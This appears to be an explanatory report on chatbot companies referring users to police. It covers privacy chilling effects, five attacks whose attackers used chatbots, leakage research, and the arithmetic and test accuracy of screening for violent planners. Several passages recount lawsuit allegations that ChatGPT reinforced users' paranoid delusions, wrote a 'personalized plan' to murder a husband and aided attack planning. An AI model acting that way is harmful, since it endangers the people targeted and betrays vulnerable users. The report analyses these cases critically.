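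Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. Tucker described their method to Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. They had people rate whether each of 282 search terms might get a user into trouble with the government or embarrass the user in front of a friend. They tracked weekly search data through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. American searches for the terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. Tucker had expected no effect, while Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, had expected one. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a report that Americans had stopped making such searches "a wild exaggeration", but accepted a small, definite change.

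Writers reported similar caution in a 2013 PEN America survey that Hannaford cites, with 16% saying they had avoided writing or speaking about certain topics. But such surveys rely on people's own accounts of why they kept quiet.

These studies concern government surveillance, and most measure what people looked up, not what they confided. A company that reports a few hundred users may frighten people less than an agency that collects data on millions, but a news story about someone arrested over a diary-like chat may frighten the people who need to talk. Research on clinical care offers a closer comparison. Cheon and colleagues cite evidence that fear of coercive intervention can lead patients to conceal suicidal thoughts.

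Recent studies do not suggest that privacy fears strongly deter people from confiding in chatbots. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants reported doing nothing to protect their privacy during empathic conversations. A few kept to text because they thought they might reveal too much by voice. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that some women feared the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot could flag them. Participants still shared sensitive details about their reproductive health.

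Neither result shows how people behave once they know about referrals. The study of women's health states that there is no evidence of proactive surveillance by popular chatbots such as ChatGPT, although OpenAI had disclosed in August 2025 that it searched for users planning to hurt others. If researchers in the field could overlook this, many users probably don't know it either. People who have stopped confiding in chatbots are also less likely to appear in studies of those who still do.

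Police referrals seem likely to deter a modest number of users from discussing violent thoughts, but nobody has measured this effect. Even a 5% fall in these conversations would be hard to notice in a chatbot's total traffic. Some of the people who stayed silent might have calmed down or sought help after talking, and a few might have been planning an attack that reviewers could have discovered.

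### The attackers an imminence test would miss

The most serious objection to a narrow exception is that someone who plans an attack for eight months will not meet an imminence test for most of that time, when the police have the most time to intervene. Cheon and colleagues accept much of this objection, but they keep imminence as the normal rule because a referral about an immediate danger to a known target is more likely to prevent harm and less likely to rest on speculation. If companies dropped the rule entirely, they would report people for what they might do rather than for plans they had revealed.

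*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) supports a legal duty to report, but concedes that it may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it is unclear whether there is a credible threat of imminent harm. The paper also warns that a police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm, so reporting more people creates a physical risk as well as reducing privacy. It recommends that experts screen worrying messages first.

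The exception for concrete preparations would catch some long-term planners. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, though, this depends on whether the Act lets companies report a danger with no date. The exception would still miss people who mean to kill but write only about their anger or their fantasies. It could catch many of the attackers who use chatbots if most of them mention getting a weapon or scouting a location, but if most write only fantasies, confidentiality will lead to more deaths than its defenders hope.

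## How often attackers left warnings in chatbot logs

The case for having companies report more users depends on a fair number of attackers revealing their intentions to a chatbot first. If few do, a lower referral threshold would expose many private conversations and stop hardly any attacks. But companies may hold warnings that the police could get nowhere else if most attackers do this. The evidence consists of five public cases and some older research on what attackers told their friends and families.

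### Five attacks since January 2025

The table covers attacks on the public or on a school since 1 January 2025 in which the police, prosecutors, a court or the chatbot company has linked the attacker to a chatbot. The fifth column shows whether the company told the police before the attack.

| Attack | Used a chatbot? | Warning in the log? | Flagged at the time? | Police told? | Earliest known warning | Who disclosed the log |
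|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, January 2025 | Yes | Probably | Unknown | No | Unknown | Police |
| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Yes, according to prosecutors | Yes | Unknown | No | Despair for months; last question within three minutes | Prosecutors, then the press |
| Palm Springs clinic bombing, May 2025 | Yes, according to the FBI | Probably | Unknown | No sign of it | Unknown | FBI, in summary |
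| Pirkkala school stabbing, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No sign of it | Up to nearly four months | The attacker's manifesto, then court documents |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the first account | No | At least eight months | The press, then the victims' lawyers |

We know of a flag only in the Tumbler Ridge case, and OpenAI acknowledged it after the press found out. In the other four cases, the software may have flagged nothing, or a reviewer may have read the messages and dismissed them.

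In Las Vegas, an American soldier on leave shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel. Seven bystanders had minor injuries. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). The questions police described were practical ones about materials. His grievances were in a document and letters on his phone, so a reviewer who saw only those questions would not have learned his motive. He also wrote on his phone that he did not intend to kill anyone but himself.

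OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities, so the model treated at least some of his questions as possibly dangerous. But a chatbot can add a warning without alerting a reviewer. The FBI had no record of him as a threat, and his wife told officials she didn't believe he would want to hurt anyone.

The allegations in the Florida State case remain unproven. Prosecutors say a student killed two people and wounded five or six others (accounts differ) on the Tallahassee campus on 17 April 2025. Chaney (2026) reported in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that his trial had been delayed until June 2027. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

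WCTV, a local television station, first reported the contents of the messages, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). Mother Jones also obtained the logs and found that the defendant had been lonely and suicidal for months. He told ChatGPT that women hated him. After a failed attempt to date someone, he asked what the point of life was when everybody saw him as a bug, and then how the country would react to a shooting at FSU (WKMG ClickOrlando, 2026). According to WCTV, he also asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. He asked his last question, a practical one about his gun, less than three minutes before the first victim was shot.

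Whether a referral could have helped depends largely on when he asked how the country would react. If he asked weeks before the attack, a reviewer could have read the question alongside the months of suicidal messages and called someone. If he asked on the day of the attack, even a fast referral might have been too late, and no referral could have helped after his last question.

OpenAI says it identified the account only after learning of the shooting, and then gave it to the police (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*). The account could still have been flagged earlier without anyone connecting it to the shooter. In court, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An earlier flag would damage that defence, so the lawsuit may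 reveal whether there was one, which the table lists as unknown.

On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. Shortly before the attack, he emailed a manifesto to the newspaper *Iltalehti*. It set out his plans and showed that he was deliberately targeting girls, according to Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*. In the manifesto, he also claimed to have used ChatGPT. Citing a CNN report on court documents, Mother Jones wrote that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months and made hundreds of queries, some about mass killings. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, refers instead to hundreds of "searches or queries described as involving AI", so some of them may not have been messages to ChatGPT.

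Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the boy spent months refining his manifesto and his plan with a chatbot. If so, he showed the chatbot a document announcing the attack long before the newspaper received one. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the case by April 2026.

The Palm Springs case has the weakest evidence of the five. A man died when he set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in California, and the U.S. Department of Justice has charged a second man with supplying materials. According to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database, the FBI says an AI chat program helped in the planning. This is enough to count the case as chatbot use. The log probably also held questions a trained reader would have noticed, but that is an inference from a summary.

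A sixth case falls just outside the period. Before a knife attack that seriously injured three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024, a student reportedly asked ChatGPT about the consequences of killing random people (AI Incident Database). This case suggests that the pattern began before journalists started looking for it in 2025.

The Tumbler Ridge log is the longest and most explicit of those made public. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, the plaintiffs claim in their filing that the shooter had played out the attack with the chatbot dozens of times. Johnson quotes an alleged reply from ChatGPT telling her she had "bridged fantasy and reality". If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT's assessment of the danger was blunter than the one OpenAI's reviewers reached in June 2025. However, the published extract is undated, so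 the reply may have come after their decision.

### What a reader could have recognised

The word "warning" covers messages that differ a good deal in how much they would have told someone who didn't know what was coming.

The clearest warnings are statements of intent, such as "I am going to do it", though a reviewer still has to decide whether the user means it. Only the Tumbler Ridge extracts are known to contain such a statement. The Pirkkala log probably contained one too, if the boy typed in drafts of his manifesto.

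Planning questions, such as those in the Las Vegas case, are more common, and police or prosecutors have described some in every case in the table. They can be alarming in combination, but hunters, chemistry students and crime novelists ask many of the same things. A planning question usually becomes a warning because of something else in the same log, such as a grievance, a named place or a deadline.

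Some users keep returning to earlier attackers. The Tumbler Ridge shooter repeatedly asked how people online would see her after a mass shooting, and the Florida State defendant asked what happened to school shooters. Andrea Ringrose, a threat-assessment specialist in Vancouver, described cases involving chatbots to Mother Jones as "facilitated fixation". Vulnerable people look for validation of their feelings, she said, and find a tool that also answers their practical questions. Threat assessors take an interest in past attackers seriously because many attackers want to imitate or outdo an earlier one. But many people follow true crime, and few of them are dangerous.

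Other messages look harmless until the reader knows what happened later. A student who asks when the student union is busy probably wants to find a table at lunch. A lonely young man who says that women hate him needs help, but he resembles a great many other lonely young men. Prosecutors can now read both messages as steps towards a shooting, but a reviewer in early 2025 would have had little reason to do so.

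The count depends on what qualifies as a warning. If only a stated intention qualifies, one of the five attackers left a warning, assuming the plaintiffs quote her accurately, and a second probably did. If planning questions also qualify, all five probably did. To catch all five, a company would have to review people who had asked practical questions and never threatened anybody.

Someone who describes a detailed fantasy of an attack may not carry it out. Mother Jones recounts a Wall Street Journal story about a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the company knows of no violence by him since. If he had attacked, his log would look like a clear warning. His case doesn't show how often such people go on to attack.

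### Killings at home

Domestic killings should be counted separately from mass shootings. Relatives and partners kill far more people than mass shooters do, and other people have often seen their earlier violence or threats. What they write to a chatbot may also be quite different.

In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. A lawsuit described by Mother Jones alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs, including that his mother had tried to poison him, and called the supposed poisoning attempt a "betrayal". That account includes no threat or plan. Someone reading the conversation might have concluded that the man was seriously ill and that his delusions centred on his mother. That would be a good reason to get him help, but it would not clearly justify a call to the police under OpenAI's threshold.

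A North Carolina lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the allegation is true, the log contained both a named target and a method, but so far this is only one side's account.

Harassment cases may show up even more plainly in logs. Court documents cited by Mother Jones describe a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women. He had treated ChatGPT as his therapist and closest friend, and used it to convince himself that he was in the right. He wrote about particular people over a long period, which gives a reviewer the best chance of working out who is in danger.

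Two or three lawsuits and a guilty plea are far too few to estimate what share of domestic killers leave warnings in chatbot logs. Most domestic killings get little national coverage, and detectives who already have a suspect and a confession may never check the suspect's chatbot logs.

### The lowest share the cases imply

Turning the public attacks into a rate requires a list of attacks compiled without regard to chatbots. The FBI publishes one for the United States. It counts active shooter incidents, in which someone is killing or trying to kill people in a populated area, regardless of how many people die. *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States in 2024*, published in 2025, recorded 24 incidents in 2024 and 48 in 2023.

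If the annual number has stayed between those two figures, there were between 46 and 92 incidents in the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026. Of the attacks in the table, only the Florida State shooting counts as one of these incidents, because the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attackers used explosives and the other two attacks happened abroad. One case is 2.2% of 46 and 1.1% of 92, which implies that at least 1 to 2% of American active shooters in this period left a warning in a chatbot log.

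This depends heavily on which list is used. Researchers often use a narrower definition of a mass public shooting, which requires at least four deaths. The Florida State shooting killed two people, so none of the American attacks in the table would count and the floor would be zero. The floor would also be zero under the FBI's definition if someone other than the gunman wrote the Florida State messages.

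The true share is almost certainly higher than 1 or 2%, because the calculation counts every attacker without a published log as having written nothing. For most of these attacks, the public doesn't know whether the attacker had a chatbot account.

Chatbot logs are also slow to become public. The Florida State messages came out about a year after the shooting. The full text of the worst Tumbler Ridge messages came out ten months after the attack, and only because a judge refused to keep them sealed. Prosecutors may be holding a log from a shooting in the summer of 2026 for a trial in 2028. If the attacker died in the attack, there may be no trial, and the log may come out only if his victims sue or somebody leaks it.

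Investigators also have to think to check chatbot logs. A threat-assessment leader told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them threats of workplace violence. In each case, investigators found the chatbot use because they were already examining the person for other reasons. He thought other cases were probably going unnoticed because most companies "don't even know to look for them".

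More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that largely keep their conversations from OpenAI. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that there was "probably no visibility" into violent talk on them. After an attack, the police could still get the attacker's chat log from the employer if they knew it existed.

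### Why published logs are so alarming

All five attackers in the table probably left a warning, but that doesn't mean all attackers who use chatbots do. A log usually becomes public because it contains something relevant to the case. Police mention a chatbot at a press conference when it helped with the plan, prosecutors put messages in evidence when they help to prove intent, and victims' lawyers quote whatever makes the company look negligent. A log containing only ordinary requests, such as recipes or help with a tax return, would probably stay private.

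Selective publication can make warnings seem much more common than they are. Suppose 50 attackers used chatbots and ten of them wrote something alarming. If the authorities publish half of the alarming logs and none of the others, newspaper readers hear about five logs, all of which contain warnings, even though only 20% of the attackers left one.

The messages quoted from a single log are also selected. The Florida State evidence consists of about 200 messages that somebody thought relevant, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs chose their extracts from a history of more than 10,000 messages. A reader who sees thirty frightening lines in a row will find them clearer than a reviewer would who came across them one at a time over several months, between ordinary requests.

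Hindsight makes the problem worse, because anyone who classifies these messages now, including for the table above, already knows that the users went on to attack. A fair test would be to mix attackers' logs with similar logs from people who harmed no one, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask trained readers to sort them. Some messages that look like obvious warnings in a court filing would probably not look like warnings to those readers.

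The floor of 1 to 2% understates how often attackers left warnings in chatbot logs, and the apparent 100% overstates it. The floor is a share of all attackers, most of whose logs are unknown, while the 100% is a share of the few whose logs became news. Neither figure can be used to correct the other, because nobody knows how many attackers used chatbots without writing anything that warned of violence.

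### What attackers told other people

Researchers have much better data on leakage, which is threat assessors' term for an attacker revealing his intent to someone else beforehand. Researchers have studied leakage for decades, and their samples include attackers who told nobody.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States, 1966 to 2019* (Jillian Peterson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who had carried out shootings with at least four deaths, and found that 79 of them (46.5%) had communicated their intent beforehand. Those 79 were more likely than the others to have been suicidal or to have had counselling, which led the researchers to see these warnings as closer to a cry for help than to boasting.

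The FBI's 2018 report, *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013*, found a slightly higher share. Of 63 active shooters, 35 (56%) had leaked their intent. Seven of the eight under 18 had done so, compared with 51% of the adults. The FBI chose attackers whose police files were detailed enough to study, so the sample may over-represent people who left more traces, which is a milder form of the bias in published chat logs.

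The US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) covered 67 averted plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018. In 94% of them, the plotters had told someone about their intentions or written about them, and 75% of the plots were discovered that way. These figures are high partly because the study included only averted plots. A plot that nobody hears about is much more likely to end in an attack, which would exclude it from the sample. For people who went on to attack, the shares from the other two studies are the better guide.

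| Study | Sample | Share who revealed their intent |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues (2021) | 170 American mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | 46.5% |
| FBI (2018) | 63 American active shooters, 2000–2013 | 56% |
| US Secret Service (2021) | 67 averted plots against American schools, 2006–2018 | 94% of plots |

About half of these attackers told somebody, but every person in the first two studies still carried out an attack. The FBI also looked at what people did when they noticed worrying behaviour of any kind. In 54% of cases at least one of them did nothing, and in 41% someone told the police.

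In the public cases involving chatbots, people who could have reported the attacker also failed to do so. Relatives of the Palm Springs bomber told investigators that he and another man had been "running experiments" in the garage, but they had not raised any concerns with officials (OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025)). The city's police chief said that people in online chat rooms must have known and should have called the police, according to FEDagent's *FBI*.

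### Telling a chatbot instead of a friend

It is tempting to apply the figure of about half to attackers who use chatbots. There are reasons to expect both more and less.

Someone who is ashamed of his thoughts may type them to a chatbot long before he could say them aloud, because a chatbot is available at any hour and won't look shocked, end a friendship or tell his family. He may also want practical help. Few people would ask a friend the questions that police found in Las Vegas, because the friend would want to know why. Older studies of leakage generally don't count such questions, since asking how to do something is different from announcing a plan to do it. A chatbot log can therefore contain a warning from someone who never leaked by those studies' definition.

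Long conversations also give a user more chances to reveal what he is thinking. A threat-assessment specialist with psychiatric training told Mother Jones that chatbots prolong engagement by collecting details from what a person types and mirroring his thoughts back to him. A chatbot may record many more worrying remarks than a friend would hear, and in Pirkkala one appears to have recorded hundreds over a winter.

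But much leakage needs a human audience. Some attackers want to frighten an enemy, impress a friend or recruit an accomplice, and a chatbot is no use for any of these. If Peterson and colleagues are right that other attackers leak their plans as a way of asking for help, those attackers may prefer to tell someone who could stop them. The plotters in the Secret Service study told their classmates, many of whom told an adult.

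An attacker who wants practical help from a chatbot also has a reason to hide his purpose, because the chatbot may refuse to answer if he states it. One who knows this will pose as a novelist or a hobbyist. His log will then contain planning questions with innocent explanations, which are harder to recognize as a warning than a threat made to a friend. As more users learn that companies report people to the police, the most careful attackers will be the first to stop confiding in chatbots.

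Many attackers also leave signs elsewhere, so a warning in a chatbot log does not always tell the police something they couldn't have learned another way. The Las Vegas attacker left letters and emailed a podcast. The Pirkkala attacker wrote to a newspaper, though only at the last moment. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already had a file on the household, and the shooter had signalled on social media that she wanted to do harm, according to Mother Jones. A log matters most when it comes before the other signs, as the Pirkkala log may have, or lets the police make sense of them, as the Tumbler Ridge log could have.

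The older research allows a rough guess. If half of today's attackers use chatbots for personal conversations or planning, and between 30% and 55% of those users write something recognisable as a warning, then between 15% and 28% of attackers would leave one. The 55% comes from the leakage studies, and the lower figure allows for people who hide their purpose from a machine. The figure of one half is only a guess. It is probably too high for middle-aged attackers and too low for teenagers, and it will rise as more people use chatbots every day.

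The public evidence is consistent with about a fifth of attackers having left warnings in chatbot logs, but also with 5% or 40%. At 5%, even if companies referred every one of those attackers to the police, the effect on the number of mass shootings would be hard to see. At 40%, companies would have advance warning of many attacks, though perhaps only minutes before some of them.

### What nobody has measured

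No published study has taken a complete list of attacks, found out which attackers used a chatbot, and read their logs. The share of attackers who use chatbots is therefore unknown, as is the share of those attackers who leave a warning in their logs. No one has published findings on how long before an attack the first warning typically appears, how often the company had flagged it, or whether trained readers can recognise it without knowing whether an attack followed.

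The study would not be difficult to design. The police know who the attackers were and usually have their phones, and the companies have the accounts. A researcher could take every active shooter incident since 2025, ask investigators whether the attacker had used a chatbot, and have specialists read the attackers' logs mixed in with logs from harmless users. With about 100 attackers, if 20% had left warnings, the margin of error would be roughly eight percentage points either way, which is enough to tell 5% from 40%.

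Getting access to the logs is much harder. Companies being sued over their users' messages have little reason to hand over more of them, and prosecutors don't like to release evidence before a trial. Section 58 of Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to count the cases in which they notified the police, but not to check after an attack whether the attacker had been one of their users.

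## Whether screening can tell planners from everyone else

Suppose a fifth of attackers do leave warnings in chatbot logs. A company can act on those warnings only if its software and staff can pick them out from everything else users write. Their success depends on their accuracy and on how few users are planning violence. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate this, so the example below uses invented ones.

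### From 900 million users to 968 referrals

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A chatbot has 900 million users, and one in a million of them, or 900 people, plan violence in a given year. Software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff read all the flagged conversations and pass 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users to investigators. The investigators examine these cases in depth and refer 80% of the planners and 5% of the others who reach them to the police.

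| Stage | Planners remaining | Others remaining | Planners as a share of those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | About 900 million | 0.0001% |
| After the automated flag | 810 | About 900,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 648 | About 9,000 | 7% |
| After investigation | 518 | 450 | 54% |

There are a million harmless users for every planner. If software catches 90% of planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand, only about one in 1,100 of the people it flags is planning violence. Human review and investigation then remove nearly all the false alarms, and slightly more than half of the people referred are dangerous.

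The company fails to refer 382 of the 900 planners, or 42%. The software misses 90, reviewers dismiss 162 and investigators drop another 130.

Now suppose that only one user in ten million is planning violence, and nothing else changes. There are 90 planners, and the company refers 52 of them along with the same 450 harmless people. The positive predictive value falls from about 54% to about 10%. Reviewers would struggle to notice the difference, because the number of initial flags would only fall from 900,810 to about 900,080.

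The first version of the example produces about 240 referrals a quarter, close to OpenAI's actual count of more than 200. Many other combinations of inputs would give the same total, including some in which hardly anyone referred was dangerous, so the match is no reason to think that half of OpenAI's referrals concern real planners.

### Which assumptions matter most

The calculation is easier to follow with odds, meaning the number of planners for each harmless person. At each stage, the odds rise by the share of planners kept divided by the share of others kept. The software multiplies them by 900 (90% divided by 0.1%), reviewers by 80 and investigators by 16:

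final odds = 1/1,000,000 × 900 × 80 × 16 ≈ 1.15

Odds of 1.15 to 1 mean that 54% of the company's referrals would concern planners. This share depends most on the base rate and the false-alarm rates, because either can change by a factor of ten or more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, the company would refer 45 harmless people instead of 450, and the share would rise to 92%. Catch rates mainly determine how many planners the company misses, and a perfect catch rate at the first stage would raise the share only from 54% to 56%.

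Nobody knows the base rate, and it depends on what counts as violence. The FBI lists 24 to 48 active shooter incidents a year among about 340 million Americans, which implies roughly one attacker per 7 to 14 million people. The pessimistic version of the example is therefore closer to the truth for mass shootings. Planned killings of all kinds are more common. If a tenth of the well over 10,000 killings in the United States each year involve some planning, the base rate is at least one in about 340,000, and more than three quarters of the referrals in the example would be correct. A company that looks for men planning to kill their former partners is much more likely to be right than one that looks only for school shooters.

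### Why the stages share their mistakes

Multiplying the rates works only if each rate describes the cases that reach that stage. The software removes recipes and homework questions before the reviewers see anything, and the harmless conversations it passes on are the ones that look most like plans. If a company tests its reviewers on a random batch of conversations and finds that they wrongly keep 1% of the harmless ones, it can't use that figure in the calculation.

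The problem is worse for investigators, because both the software and a human reader have already flagged the 9,000 harmless people whose cases reach them. If investigators wrongly refer 20% of these people instead of 5%, the company reports 1,800 harmless users to the police instead of 450. The share of referrals that concern planners then falls from 54% to 22%.

Shared mistakes can also reduce the number of planners the company misses. Every stage will tend to flag planners who write openly, and the first will miss most of those who hide their purpose. If tests had measured the three catch rates on all planners, and each stage had trouble recognising the same people, the company would miss fewer than 42% of them. In the extreme case it would miss only 20%, the share its weakest stage misses by itself.

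A further check helps most when it uses information the earlier checks lacked, such as gun records and past complaints, which a company's investigator usually can't see.

### What detectors have scored in tests

Researchers have tested software on tasks that resemble finding planners, though none of the tests described here used people who went on to attack. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) evaluated a filter designed to detect mental-health crises. Verily, the health technology company where most of them work, made the filter. They used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, with 100 in each of nine categories, including violence towards others. The other half were about things like appointments, insurance and test results. Two clinicians labelled every message.

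The filter missed nine of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 others, giving it a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 99.0% and a specificity (the share of harmless cases left alone) of 99.2%. The researchers then tested it on 794 messages written by people, from a public dataset on suicide and self-harm. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 98.2%, but specificity dropped to 85.9%.

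The table applies these error rates to populations where crises are progressively rarer. The researchers themselves projected the 72%, and the other figures use the same arithmetic.

| Share of messages that describe a crisis | Correct flags, using error rates from the simulated messages | Correct flags, using error rates from the human-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the tests | 99% | 87% |
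| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.7% |
| One in a million | 0.012% | 0.0007% |

OpenAI's general moderation model, which the researchers ran for comparison, raised fewer false alarms than the Verily filter but missed more crises. It wrongly flagged one of the 900 harmless simulated messages and missed 523 of the 900 crises. With crises at 2% of messages, its projected predictive value was 89.5%, higher than the Verily filter's. The model is not designed to cover every category in the test, which partly explains the misses. A company could still choose a model like this one to keep its review queue short and then advertise how rarely it raises false alarms.

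Both sets of messages were easier to classify than real conversations. About 91% of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger outright. The harmless messages included none from crime writers or people furious with a boss, so the filter rarely had to separate a threat from something that sounds like one. Each message also stood alone, and Nelson and colleagues warn that safety filters fail more often in longer exchanges. They conclude that such a filter raises too many false alarms to be used without people checking its output.

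The same error rate is also much worse per message than per user. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages at random, someone who sent 1,000 in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The share of users affected would be smaller in practice because mistakes cluster. A thriller writer may set off dozens of flags, while most users set off none. But a detector that judged messages one at a time would still have to be far more accurate than anything in this test to wrongly flag only 0.1% of users, as in the worked example.

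Companies must also decide what they are looking for. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had six language models label conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. They sampled 1,200 conversations for each of three categories (harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime) and weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. When the models used a one-paragraph definition, they disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With detailed rules (more than 300 lines for harassment), leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000.

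The detailed rules settled cases that a one-paragraph definition leaves open, such as fiction without a real target and hostility aimed at the chatbot. A company could write similar rules for violence and would probably raise fewer false flags. But even two disagreements per 1,000 conversations is more than the number of false flags the example allows per 1,000 users, and most users have many conversations. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right, because several models can make the same mistake. And rules that define a threat can't show whether the user means it.

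People were less consistent than the models. On 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing AI safety, three human annotators with the same detailed rules disagreed on 30% of the labels for non-violent crime, compared with 8% for three leading models. The gap was much smaller for harassment. A common human mistake was to mark death threats that had no identifiable target without working through the rules, which is the kind of error human review is supposed to correct in the software.

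### Violent messages in real chats

The closest look at violent language in real private chats is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that conversations with chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers had a language model read each message along with the three before it and look for 28 features, including violent thoughts about other people.

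The model marked 133 messages as violent thoughts. Two researchers read all of them and confirmed 82, or 61.7%. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81, or 85.2%. The model was worse at recognising violence even though the researchers had set a strict cutoff to avoid false marks and had revised their instructions several times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements. They did not read the whole archive, so they can't say how many violent messages the model missed.

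The 62% success rate is less reassuring than it may look beside the 0.09% in the worked example, because the two measure different things. The researchers confirmed that messages expressed violent thoughts, not that anyone was planning an attack. One participant believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that he had to kill its employees. A reviewer would have to take such a message seriously, whatever the user's state of mind, and would still have to guess whether the user could or would act on it.

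The 82 messages amount to about one in 4,800, but this rate can't be applied to the general population. The participants came forward because something had gone badly wrong, and a few of them wrote tens of thousands of messages. A random sample of ordinary users would give a usable rate. OpenAI could estimate the rate for violence, as it has for suicide. In October 2025 it said that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

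### What suicide prediction has taught

Psychiatrists had the same statistical problem in predicting suicide long before chatbots existed. In 1983 the American psychiatrist Alex Pokorny reported on 4,800 patients admitted to a veterans' hospital, 67 of whom later killed themselves. He tried to identify those patients in advance from risk factors, singly and in combination. Every method missed many of the deaths and wrongly flagged too many other patients to be workable.

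Suicide should be easier to predict than mass violence. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, which is 140 times the base rate in the first version of the worked example, and many of them had seen a doctor who could have asked about it. But Nelson and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that clinicians detect psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance.

Computer models trained on medical records have since become fairly good at ranking patients by risk, but suicide is so rare that few of the patients they identify as high-risk go on to kill themselves. Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed these models in 2019 and found that for most of them, the share was about 1% or less.

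Some hospitals still use such weak predictions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a model that identifies the 0.1% of its patients at highest risk of suicide, and clinicians then review their treatment and contact them. John McCarthy and colleagues reported in 2021 that these patients kept more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, although deaths did not clearly fall. The great majority would not have killed themselves even without this help, but a call from a clinician does them little harm. A company cannot assume that referring a user to the police will do as little harm.

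### Harmless writing that looks like a plan

Fiction is hard to screen because a convincing fictional murder needs a motive, an opportunity and a way to avoid getting caught, just as a real one does. Fazl Barez, the Oxford researcher Al Jazeera interviewed, gave the example that a low threshold would wrongly flag a novelist exploring how a murder plot might unfold (Grenada Chronicle). The context may make the fiction obvious, as when the user pastes in earlier chapters, but it may also be missing, because people often open a new conversation to check a single detail.

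Venting can look like planning because it is sincere, in the first person, and usually about someone real. A woman who types after a custody hearing that she could kill her ex-husband gives his name, their relationship and her grievance, all things a reviewer looks for. She doesn't mention any preparations, but many people who are making them haven't told the chatbot yet.

Researchers ask the same questions as people planning attacks. Barez mentioned graduate students in biology or chemistry, who may have to study how a pathogen could be misused in order to prevent that misuse. Their questions may be more detailed and persistent than a dangerous person's, so software that scores conversations by their technical content will tend to give the student a higher risk score than the attacker.

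A dark joke may use the same words as a threat, because the humour lies in the tone or in what both sides know. Friends who have heard someone's jokes for years can tell the difference, but a reviewer has only the text. People also say things to software that they would never say to anyone who could be frightened, including threats to the software itself.

Berlin and Swanda suggest labelling intent and content separately, which would help with some of these cases. Software that gives each conversation a single score for violence would probably flag a historian who pastes in a killer's manifesto and asks for a summary, despite the historian having no violent intent. It would probably miss a man who asks when his former wife's street is quietest, because he may intend to hurt her but his question contains no violent content.

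### What a longer history adds

According to Grenada Chronicle's reprint of the Al Jazeera article, Barez thinks identifying a credible threat may require looking at several of a user's interactions. A question about a crowded building is stronger evidence of a threat if the user has spent a month writing about people he hates who work there than if he has spent it planning a conference.

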